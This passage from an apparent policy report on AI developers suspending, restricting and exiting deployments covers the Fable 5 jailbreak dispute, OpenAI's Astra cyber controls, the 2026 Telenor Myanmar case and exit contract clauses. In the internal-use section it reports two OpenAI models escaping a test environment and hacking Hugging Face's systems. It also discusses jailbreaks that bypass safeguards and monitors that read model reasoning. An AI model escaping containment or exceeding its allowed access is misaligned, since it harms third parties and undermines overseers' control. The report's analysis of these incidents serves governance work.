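Anthropic's later tests supported this. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that its original and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong.

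The government had one good argument for acting quickly, which was that officials couldn't be sure on the first day how widely the bypass would work, and a broad bypass of a model this capable could have done a lot of damage over a weekend. But the order didn't fit that danger very well, because it would have shut out a Canadian hospital's security team while leaving an American criminal free to use the bypass. The order also came only ten days after an executive order had set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted.

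The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

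It isn't clear how much that fix mattered to the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic also offered the government more early access to its models. Either way, the fix left nearly all of the service running. If the government had shown Anthropic the evidence first, the company could have started on the classifier without disconnecting anyone.

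### Restricting Astra before release

OpenAI found a more serious problem with its model Astra, but it did so before release. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

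OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. The new controls included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt it (Muncaster, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed "a little longer" to release the model safely (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

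On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. During testing, Astra had found two unknown flaws and combined them into one attack. OpenAI said a broad release was coming soon, but that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cybersecurity features. According to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepted that the limits would also stop some legitimate security work.

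OpenAI could restrict Astra without breaking a contract or disrupting customers because no customer had built anything on it yet. A developer that discovers the same danger after release has to restrict the model while people are using it. This is a strong reason to test for dangerous abilities before launch and to open access in stages.

Astra's safeguards can still disrupt customers. OpenAI warned that they might flag ordinary work as misuse, even work unrelated to security. ChatGPT and Codex users may get a chance to review the flagged action, while a task run through the API stops. The API customer keeps its account, but a long overnight job could be left half finished. OpenAI could reduce the disruption by telling API customers why a task stopped and letting them resume it from a saved point.

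Muncaster also quoted security professionals who were unimpressed. John Strand, who owns a security firm, said AI companies had spent more than a year warning that safeguards were needed without adopting them, and that the companies needed outside oversight. Nick Mo, the head of another firm, argued that criminals already had similar abilities from open-weight models stripped of their safeguards, so restrictions mostly hurt legitimate customers. His objection is strong where open models are as good, but much weaker for a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself, if no open model can do the same.

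### Continued use inside the company

A developer can withdraw a model from the public while its own staff keep using it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the danger that prompted the withdrawal. A few hundred identified employees with logged access pose a much smaller risk of misuse than the public does. But if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, ending public access may leave the most serious risk in place.

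In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. It later said, based on further tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. The models were apparently more dangerous inside OpenAI than they would have been with the safeguards applied to customer use.

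Current frameworks only partly cover internal use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than those it has already analysed. This duty only requires disclosure, so Anthropic can comply and keep using the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, applies to internal models in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight.

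| What has gone wrong | First correction for the public | Internal use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow trick gets past a safeguard | Retrain the filter and send blocked requests to a weaker model | Continue |
| A trick unlocks a whole class of dangerous help | Block the subject, or suspend the model if the block fails | Continue for named staff, with logs |
| The model takes dangerous actions by itself | Suspend its ability to act, or the whole model | Stop, except for isolated tests |
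| Thieves could copy the weights | Keep serving it if hosting doesn't add to the risk | Move the weights to safer storage and cut staff access |

Internal use also gives the developer a commercial advantage. If a developer calls a model too dangerous to sell but uses it to build its own products, customers may reasonably suspect that safety was an excuse. The developer should announce what it still uses the model for and let an outside evaluator check that staff follow the limits on its use.

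In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would delete a dangerous model's weights if it couldn't adequately protect them from theft. It has also promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases. A developer that makes both promises should decide beforehand which one takes priority. Because deletion can't be undone, it should delete the weights only after offline storage has proved inadequate.

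### Open weights

In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through the API. People who had already downloaded Gemma could still run it, because Google had no way to recall their copies.

Besides withholding support and later versions, a developer in this position can ask other sites to stop hosting the files, which at least makes the model harder for casual users to find. If the danger is severe, the developer should put more effort into protecting the people who might be attacked. For instance, if an open model turns out to help with pathogens, the developer could privately tell companies that make DNA to order which sequences to watch for.

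A developer that publishes a model's weights can't correct a mistake later, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before release. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that a model might be unable to pass the policy's misuse tests if outsiders had the weights, because outsiders can easily remove safeguards with further training. A developer should test both the model it plans to publish and the version an attacker could make from it.

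### When severity overrides notice

A developer should withdraw a model without notice if it could cause grave and irreversible harm, adds substantially to what attackers can already do, and can't be made safe enough by a quicker correction. Signing early should not exempt a customer from the withdrawal. The narrow access suggested for the hospital is different because it is allowed only if the hospital's use doesn't carry the danger.

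It is harder to decide how much proof to demand while the facts are uncertain. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. A jailbreak that lets a beginner attack many power grids at the first attempt would score high on nearly every measure. The companies have an interest in lenient scoring, so independent researchers should help set the scale.

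A small calculation shows how the evidence and the available fixes interact. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a report of danger is right, and that if it is, the model does *h* units of extra harm a day. Suspending the model costs customers *c* units a day. While the developer investigates, suspension does less harm than carrying on if:

*p·h* > *c*

Suppose the report has a 5 per cent chance of being right, the model does 1,000 units of harm a day if it is, and users would lose 10 units of benefit a day if the model were suspended. The expected harm is 50 units a day, so the developer should suspend the model. Engineers then finish a filter that blocks 90 per cent of the harm, but users lose 2 units a day because it wrongly refuses some requests. With the filter, the expected total loss is 5 + 2, or 7 units a day, which is less than the 10 from suspension, so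 the developer should restore the model. If the possible harm were 10,000 units a day, the filter would leave 50 units of expected harm, and the model should stay off unless the filter could block more than 98.4 per cent of the harm.

Severe harm can therefore justify a suspension on quite weak evidence, at least for a few days. But *h* counts only the harm this model adds. If attackers can do the same thing with ten other models, *h* is close to zero, and even proof of the jailbreak wouldn't justify a shutdown. This was the core of Anthropic's complaint about Fable 5.

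That reasoning can be abused, because every developer can point to the others. Anthropic's current policy partly guards against this. If the company relies heavily on such a comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee it, must both approve. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. A developer that finds a flaw shared by its rivals should warn them and propose that they all fix it by the same date.

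The longer a suspension lasts, the more evidence it should require. A credible report from a competent tester might justify switching a model off for three days. Before extending the suspension, the developer should reproduce the problem, compare the model with others already available, and check whether a filter or a restriction on users would be enough. If the suspension is to last more than a few weeks, the developer should publish its reasons and have someone outside the company confirm them. Governments should meet the same standard, and in an emergency they could show the evidence to the developer in confidence.

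If the developer can't give customers notice, it should tell them within an hour of the shutdown which model to use instead, whether the shutdown is likely to be temporary, and when they will hear more. It should directly contact hospitals and other customers whose services people depend on, because a patient may be relying on the model at that moment.

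## Data, handover and remedy after the exit

A developer that ends a service still holds records of how people used it and may have left models, passwords and trained staff with the customer. Mishandling these can hurt people more than ending the service did. The Norwegian phone company Telenor, which sold its Myanmar business after a military coup, now faces a criminal investigation and a lawsuit over what it gave the new rulers and the buyer.

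### Telenor leaves Myanmar

Telenor, majority-owned by the Norwegian state, began operating in Myanmar in 2014 and had about 18 million subscribers there by 2021. It stored their names, addresses, identity numbers, call logs and locations. It had also bought equipment for listening to calls live, which the authorities had demanded. Justice For Myanmar, a campaign group, says Telenor bought the equipment in November 2017 and received it in February 2018. Telenor installed and tested the equipment but says it never activated it. EU sanctions had covered such equipment since April 2018.

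Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Final Statement* (2025) of Norway's National Contact Point (NCP), which hears complaints against Norwegian companies under the OECD Guidelines. The statement responds to a complaint that SOMO filed in July 2021 for 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar, which stayed anonymous for their safety.

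Telenor complied with 86 per cent of official requests for customers' past records in 2019 and 94 per cent in 2020. After the coup, it complied with all of them. It received 153 requests during 2021, and a single request could cover several people. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that the junta obtained data on about 1,300 customers, and Telenor did not dispute this figure with the Contact Point. Two weeks after the coup, Telenor also stopped publishing the authorities' orders because it had learned that publishing them could endanger its staff.

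The junta also pressed Telenor to activate the interception equipment, and Telenor decided it could not stay. It considered giving back its licence, switching off the network abruptly or selling the business. It chose a sale because this would keep phones working for subscribers, hospitals and banks, preserve 734 jobs, and maintain a fourth mobile operator independent of the army. On 8 July 2021, it announced it would sell to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million.

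By November, Telenor knew that the junta would probably require a local company to take a majority stake. The local company was Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate with close ties to the military. Telenor ran a background check on it and went ahead with the sale without ever speaking to it. When the sale closed on 25 March 2022, the new owners received the stored customer data and the interception equipment. The sale therefore did not preserve a fourth independent operator, which had been one of Telenor's main reasons for choosing a sale.

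### Why the due diligence fell short

Telenor gave the Contact Point a human rights impact assessment that it had updated on 18 November 2021. The assessment covered immediate abandonment and insolvency but not the sale of a working business, although Telenor had announced such a sale four months earlier. Telenor said that it had assessed the sale too, but that sharing those documents would put people at risk.

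The Norwegian NCP concluded that Telenor's due diligence did not match how severe and likely the harm was. Telenor should have made a new, thorough assessment when it learned about the local owner, rather than only a background check, because a majority owner close to the junta would have less interest in protecting customers. The sale contract also did not require the buyer, M1, to adopt human rights policies. M1 had only said in conversation that it hoped to continue Telenor's work in this area.

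After the coup, Telenor made the safety of its staff its first priority and did not list the safety of customers among its priorities. The Contact Point accepted that the danger to staff was real but, in its most disputed finding, thought it improbable that this danger ruled out every measure to protect customers, in every case and at all times. It found no sign that Telenor had helped the customers most at risk or advised them on how the army might misuse their records. Telenor counted at least 125 calls and meetings about human rights in Myanmar during 2021, but it had consulted none of the 474 organisations behind the complaint.

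Telenor also had no exit plan when the coup came, despite warning signs. The army had kept much of its power during Myanmar's years of reform, and had shown in its 2017 campaign against the Rohingya minority how brutal it could be. In January 2021, a consultancy that Telenor had hired warned that the authorities' demands were growing more severe.

### Telenor's reply

Telenor (2025) rejected several of these conclusions on the day they were published. It agreed that due diligence should include everyone affected, but said that an employer cannot give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk. It said this was consistent with the UN Guiding Principles.

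Deleting the data would have required such an instruction. Telenor told the Contact Point that its data centre was in an area under martial law, where staff who deleted records could have faced execution without trial. Erasing so much data would have taken a long time, and the army would probably have noticed before the staff finished. Telenor also needed the data to keep the network running.

The company said it had helped customers by teaching digital skills, publishing the authorities' requests until it had to stop, pressing for legal limits on interception, and keeping the equipment switched off. It complained that the Contact Point had overlooked critical facts by leaving out confidential evidence. It agreed that companies should plan a responsible exit before entering an unstable country, but said international standards did not formally include this until 2022 or 2023.

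Telenor's argument about deletion is convincing, because nobody could safely remove the data by the time the company wanted it gone. If it had kept records for a shorter time before the coup, there would have been less to hand over, and no technician would have had to risk death. The argument is a weaker excuse for the sale contract, since negotiating terms with a Lebanese buyer would hardly have endangered a technician in Yangon. Those terms might still have achieved little, since any owner would probably have had to obey the junta, as the Contact Point itself accepted.

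The complaint about evidence also has some merit. The Contact Point refused to accept documents that it couldn't share with the complainants, and acknowledged that seeing more might have changed some of its assessments. It also left open whether the OECD Guidelines strictly required an exit plan at the time. But even if they didn't, Telenor should have reassessed the sale in November 2021, because companies already had a well-established duty to update their due diligence when circumstances changed.

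### Who owes a remedy, and how much

The Contact Point did not decide whether Telenor's records led to any particular arrest. Many companies held data on the same people, and Telenor's may have been only one source among several. But it thought that giving user data to a junta that uses it to watch its opponents may in general count as contributing to harm. Under OECD guidance, that depends on how much the company raised the risk, whether it could foresee the harm, and whether it did anything to reduce it. The Contact Point placed Telenor between contributing to the harm and being linked to it. It said it didn't need to be more exact, because a company's duty to provide remedy depends on the nature and extent of its part in the harm.

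It recommended that Telenor help to design and pay for a "digital security relief mechanism", a fund for people in Myanmar whose digital traces put them in danger. Telenor and the complainants had agreed in 2022 to explore the idea, and Telenor paid for a study of the risks, which was ready in April 2024. Talks collapsed soon afterwards. The complainants had asked Telenor for $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, to pay for secure communications, emergency grants and training. Telenor (2024) objected that this went beyond the agreement. It wanted the fund only to raise awareness of digital risks, which would do little for people whose call logs the army already has.

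The Contact Point can't enforce the recommendation, which didn't include a sum. Telenor says it will keep exploring the idea. The Contact Point is due to invite both sides to a follow-up meeting by 11 December 2026.

An AI developer would have the same trouble tracing its part in a harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interior ministry's officers used emotion scores in 400 interviews and detained 40 people, but would have detained only 24 without the scores. The scores led to 16 extra detentions, but nobody can tell which 16. If all 24 people who would have been detained anyway are among the 40, each detainee has a 40 per cent chance of being one of the 16. A court that requires claimants to show that the scores more likely than not caused their detention would compensate nobody. A fund could instead pay all 40 people 40 per cent of their losses. If their losses were similar, this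 would cost the same as fully compensating the right 16.

The ministry would owe most of that money, because its officers made the decisions. The developer's share would be larger if it had tuned the model for interviews or ignored warnings about the scores. A reasonable minimum for that share is what the ministry paid for the feature after the developer learned how officers used it. The Norwegian Contact Point cited an Australian case about Cambodian families to support this kind of payment, in which a company passes on revenue it earned in breach of the OECD Guidelines.

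Besides paying compensation, the developer could publish the model's error rates so that defence lawyers can challenge the scores, and pay independent experts to review old cases. Someone still in detention would probably value these steps more than money.

### Telenor in the courts

On 8 April 2026, a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, sued Telenor in Norway on behalf of customers whose records it had shared. The lawsuit covers at least 1,253 phone numbers. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026), in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, put the claim at 125 million kroner, or 100,000 kroner (about €9,000) per customer. The total is a small fraction of the fund that the complainants had proposed, because the lawsuit covers only people whose data Telenor handed over on request, while the fund was meant to help the much larger number whose records went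 to the buyer.

*Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA*, published by the Open Society Justice Initiative, which supports the plaintiffs, describes what happened to Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former member of parliament. The army asked for his phone records on 31 October 2021. Telenor's subsidiary handed them over, although an internal assessment had found that this would probably lead to his arrest. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November, a closed court sentenced him to death in January 2022, and the junta hanged him that July. His widow is one of the plaintiffs, who will have to show how far the records contributed.

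Telenor argued that each customer should sue separately. On 17 September 2026, the Asker and Bærum District Court, near Oslo, let the case continue as a class action that includes every affected customer who doesn't opt out. Telenor appealed to the Borgarting Court of Appeal on 16 October, and the plaintiffs replied on 2 November, according to SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*. Flamman's *Telenor lämnade Myanmar*, published on 26 November, mentioned no ruling on the appeal. Telenor denies that it owes damages, and the courts have so far considered only how the case should proceed.

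Two days before the district court's decision, Norwegian police searched Telenor's headquarters. They suspect the company of aiding crimes against humanity by repeatedly giving customers' records to the junta, and of breaking sanctions by including the interception equipment in the sale without the foreign ministry's permission. They have not charged any individuals. Telenor told Reuters that it "had no real choice" because employees risked prison, torture or death (The Straits Times, *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*, 2026).

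The sanctions case matters to any company that leaves equipment behind. Telenor's refusal to activate the interception equipment, which it presents as an important protection for customers, protected them only as long as Telenor owned the business. The study Telenor paid for advised people in Myanmar to assume that interception was probably active on all four mobile networks by 2024.

### What an AI developer leaves behind

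For an AI developer, users' conversations are the equivalent of call logs, and the models it has installed or adapted for customers are the equivalent of interception equipment. Deleting everything is not always the safest choice.

| What remains | What the developer can do | Who might be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Delete them, return copies to users, or seal them for a court | Deletion can destroy records that users need or evidence of abuse. Keeping them exposes users to thieves, police and future owners |
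| Fine-tuned models | Disable or delete them, or give the customer a copy | Deletion can strand people who rely on the model. A copy can spread the forbidden ability and reveal private training data |
| Installed weights | Let the licence expire, or ask the customer to erase them under inspection | A sudden stop can hurt dependents. Continued use can hurt the people the tool is used on |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Revoke them, or transfer control of the customer's own data | Revoking them early can block a safety fix or a data export. Leaving them active lets intruders and former staff in |
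| Staff and contracts passed to a successor | Limit what they take with them, set conditions, or refuse the transfer | Staff may lose their jobs or face threats. Users may get a less careful supplier |

Conversation logs can be more revealing than call logs, because they contain what people said. A developer that keeps them for 30 days has much less for a government to demand, a thief to steal or a buyer to acquire than one that keeps them for five years. It should set this limit at the start, since a court or a hostile government may later forbid deletion. In May 2025, for example, a US judge hearing a copyright case involving The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to keep doing so until late September.

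Deleting the logs may not be enough if the developer has trained a model on them. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A developer that promises to erase a customer's data should therefore say whether the promise covers models trained on that data.

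A fine-tuned model is often the hardest thing to divide fairly. The customer supplied the examples and may have paid for the training, but the model usually works only with the developer's underlying model. The developer can return the examples, instructions and test results, which the customer can use to adapt another supplier's model. If the developer has banned the use for which the customer trained the model, it should still return ordinary business records, but not what the customer would need to rebuild the banned feature.

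When a successor takes over, the developer should consider who will control the data and what they could do with it. After the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the buyer of its database promised to honour the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. The buyer was a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder and subject to American courts, so people had some chance of holding it to its promises. They could have relied much less on the same promises from a company close to Myanmar's army. If a developer can't trust the successor, it should delete or return the data before the transfer, unless someone would have to risk their life to do so.

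Staff who move to a successor can face anger directed at their old employer. Telenor and the complainants agreed that some former employees in Myanmar risked punishment for their association with the military, but disagreed about how to help. Telenor offered a hotline, encrypted calls and meetings in Thailand, but the employees didn't trust an auditor who worked for Telenor to protect their identities. Before it leaves, a developer should arrange for someone independent to hear such complaints.

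### The ministry's servers

When its contract ends, the interior ministry in the invented case has the weights, the interview recordings and an archive of emotion scores on its own disconnected machines. The developer probably has a copy of any version it tuned, sample recordings the ministry sent with support requests, and the credentials its engineers used on site.

The developer should start with what it controls: it should revoke its engineers' credentials, destroy any keys that would let someone else issue updates in its name, and stop using the tuned version. It shouldn't erase everything immediately, because a person convicted partly on an emotion score may need the model and the recordings to appeal. It could give a sealed copy to a court or an independent expert outside the ministry's control, with access limited to people challenging their cases. It should delete sample recordings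 that have no bearing on any case.

The ministry's own archive raises the same conflict. Deleting it would stop officers from using old scores against people, but would also hide what the officers had done. The developer should ask the ministry to stop consulting the scores and let an independent body preserve them. The developer can't force the ministry to agree. If the ministry refuses, the developer can publish when it supplied the model, which versions, and how often they were wrong, leaving out anything that would identify interviewees.

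The developer may also employ local engineers who could disable the servers during a maintenance visit. It shouldn't ask them to do this secretly if the ministry might imprison them, and Telenor was right about that. But protecting the engineers doesn't require the developer to keep supplying updates or stay silent about the model's errors. For each measure, the developer should ask who would be in danger, how serious the danger is, and whether someone abroad could carry it out instead.

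Suppose the ministry then proposes that a local software company take over its support contract. The developer approves the company, but before the transfer a security firm owned by former police commanders buys a majority stake in it. This is close to what happened to Telenor in November 2021. The developer should stop the transfer and reassess it, even if it has already announced the deal, because its approval depended on who would control the company. It should consult lawyers or rights groups who represent interviewees, in confidence if necessary. If it can't separate the transcription work from the emotion scores under the new owner, it should withhold its engineers' documentation and let the support contract end.

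### Planning the exit before deployment

Most of these problems are easier to solve before the developer installs anything. OHCHR, whose guidance the Norwegian NCP quoted, advises companies to plan for exit at the start of a relationship and to agree in advance on transition arrangements and compensation for employees.

The plan should name the events that would make the developer reconsider the deployment. These exit triggers could include a new owner, a coup, a law that compels the developer to hand over logs, a refused inspection, or a new commitment that forbids the customer's main use. A trigger should start a reassessment rather than end the service automatically. The reassessment should have a deadline, perhaps two weeks, and the developer should provide no new features until it is finished.

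One senior person should have authority to suspend the deployment, with a deputy who can act in their absence. Neither person's bonus should depend on the customer's account. If the deployment is in a dangerous country, both should live elsewhere, and it should be clear that local staff cannot switch the model on or off. That would reduce the reason to threaten local staff, though a government might still use them as hostages.

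An expiring licence would also help, because the developer could disable the model without entering the ministry's building. Suppose the software needs a new key every 90 days, which the developer issues from abroad and the ministry loads by hand. If the developer stops issuing keys at a random time, the model will run for another 45 days on average and 90 at most. Shorter periods would end misuse sooner but create more chances for an accidental outage. A skilled administrator might reset the clock or copy the weights into other software, so the developer would also need hardware protections. Some governments will refuse a model that can stop working during an emergency. If the developer wouldn't trust such a customer with a permanent copy, it should offer a hosted service or turn down the sale.

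An expiring licence would be dangerous if the hospital had no backup. The contract should give the distress detector a grace period after the key lapses and require the hospital to practise working without the detector. The hospital also needs to be able to move its work to another supplier, so it should keep its alert records and test cases in common formats and try them on a competitor's model once a year.

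Model contract clauses already cover some of this. Besides the Responsible Contracting Project's exit clause, a developer could draw on the model terms for cloud contracts that an expert group advising the European Commission published in April 2025. These include sections on switching and exit, termination, and a provider's power to change the contract by itself. The developer would still have to add terms on installed models and changes of policy. It could start from wording like this, which a lawyer would need to adapt:

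| Situation | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| A new policy forbids a permitted use | The developer will give 90 days' written notice, or less if the use threatens life or liberty. It will refund unused fees and help the customer move any lawful use that the policy still permits |
| Control of the customer changes | The customer will tell the developer before the change, or within five days if it could not know earlier. The developer may withhold updates while it reassesses the risk to people |
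| The licence expires | The model stops when its key lapses. Functions that both parties have listed as protecting life continue for 60 days |
| A successor takes over | Neither party may pass on the model, logs or credentials until the successor accepts these terms in writing and the other party has reviewed the risks |
| The contract ends | The customer will erase the model within 30 days and let an agreed inspector confirm this. Both parties will preserve records that affected people may need as evidence |
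| The deployment has harmed people | Each party will contribute to remedy in proportion to its part in the harm, and neither may use this contract to prevent affected people from complaining |

The notice clause needs the most care. If the developer alone decides what "threatens life or liberty", it can avoid the 90 days' notice whenever it likes. The contract could let the customer ask an independent expert for a decision within a week, with the forbidden feature switched off in the meantime. For installed models, the inspection clause matters more than the promise to erase, because a ministry can sign a certificate of erasure and still keep a copy. Even an inspector can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

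The developer should publish its exit policy before it needs one. Once a year, it could report how many deployments it has ended under new commitments, how much notice it gave, which exemptions remain and when they expire. After a major exit, it should also report what happened to the data and the people who depended on the service.

Some details will have to stay secret, but developers may be able to prepare for that. Telenor mixed its human rights assessments with other sensitive material, which made them hard to share, and later concluded that companies should write such assessments as separate documents. A developer could also agree with its customer, in the original contract, on an outside expert who may read the confidential parts if someone complains.
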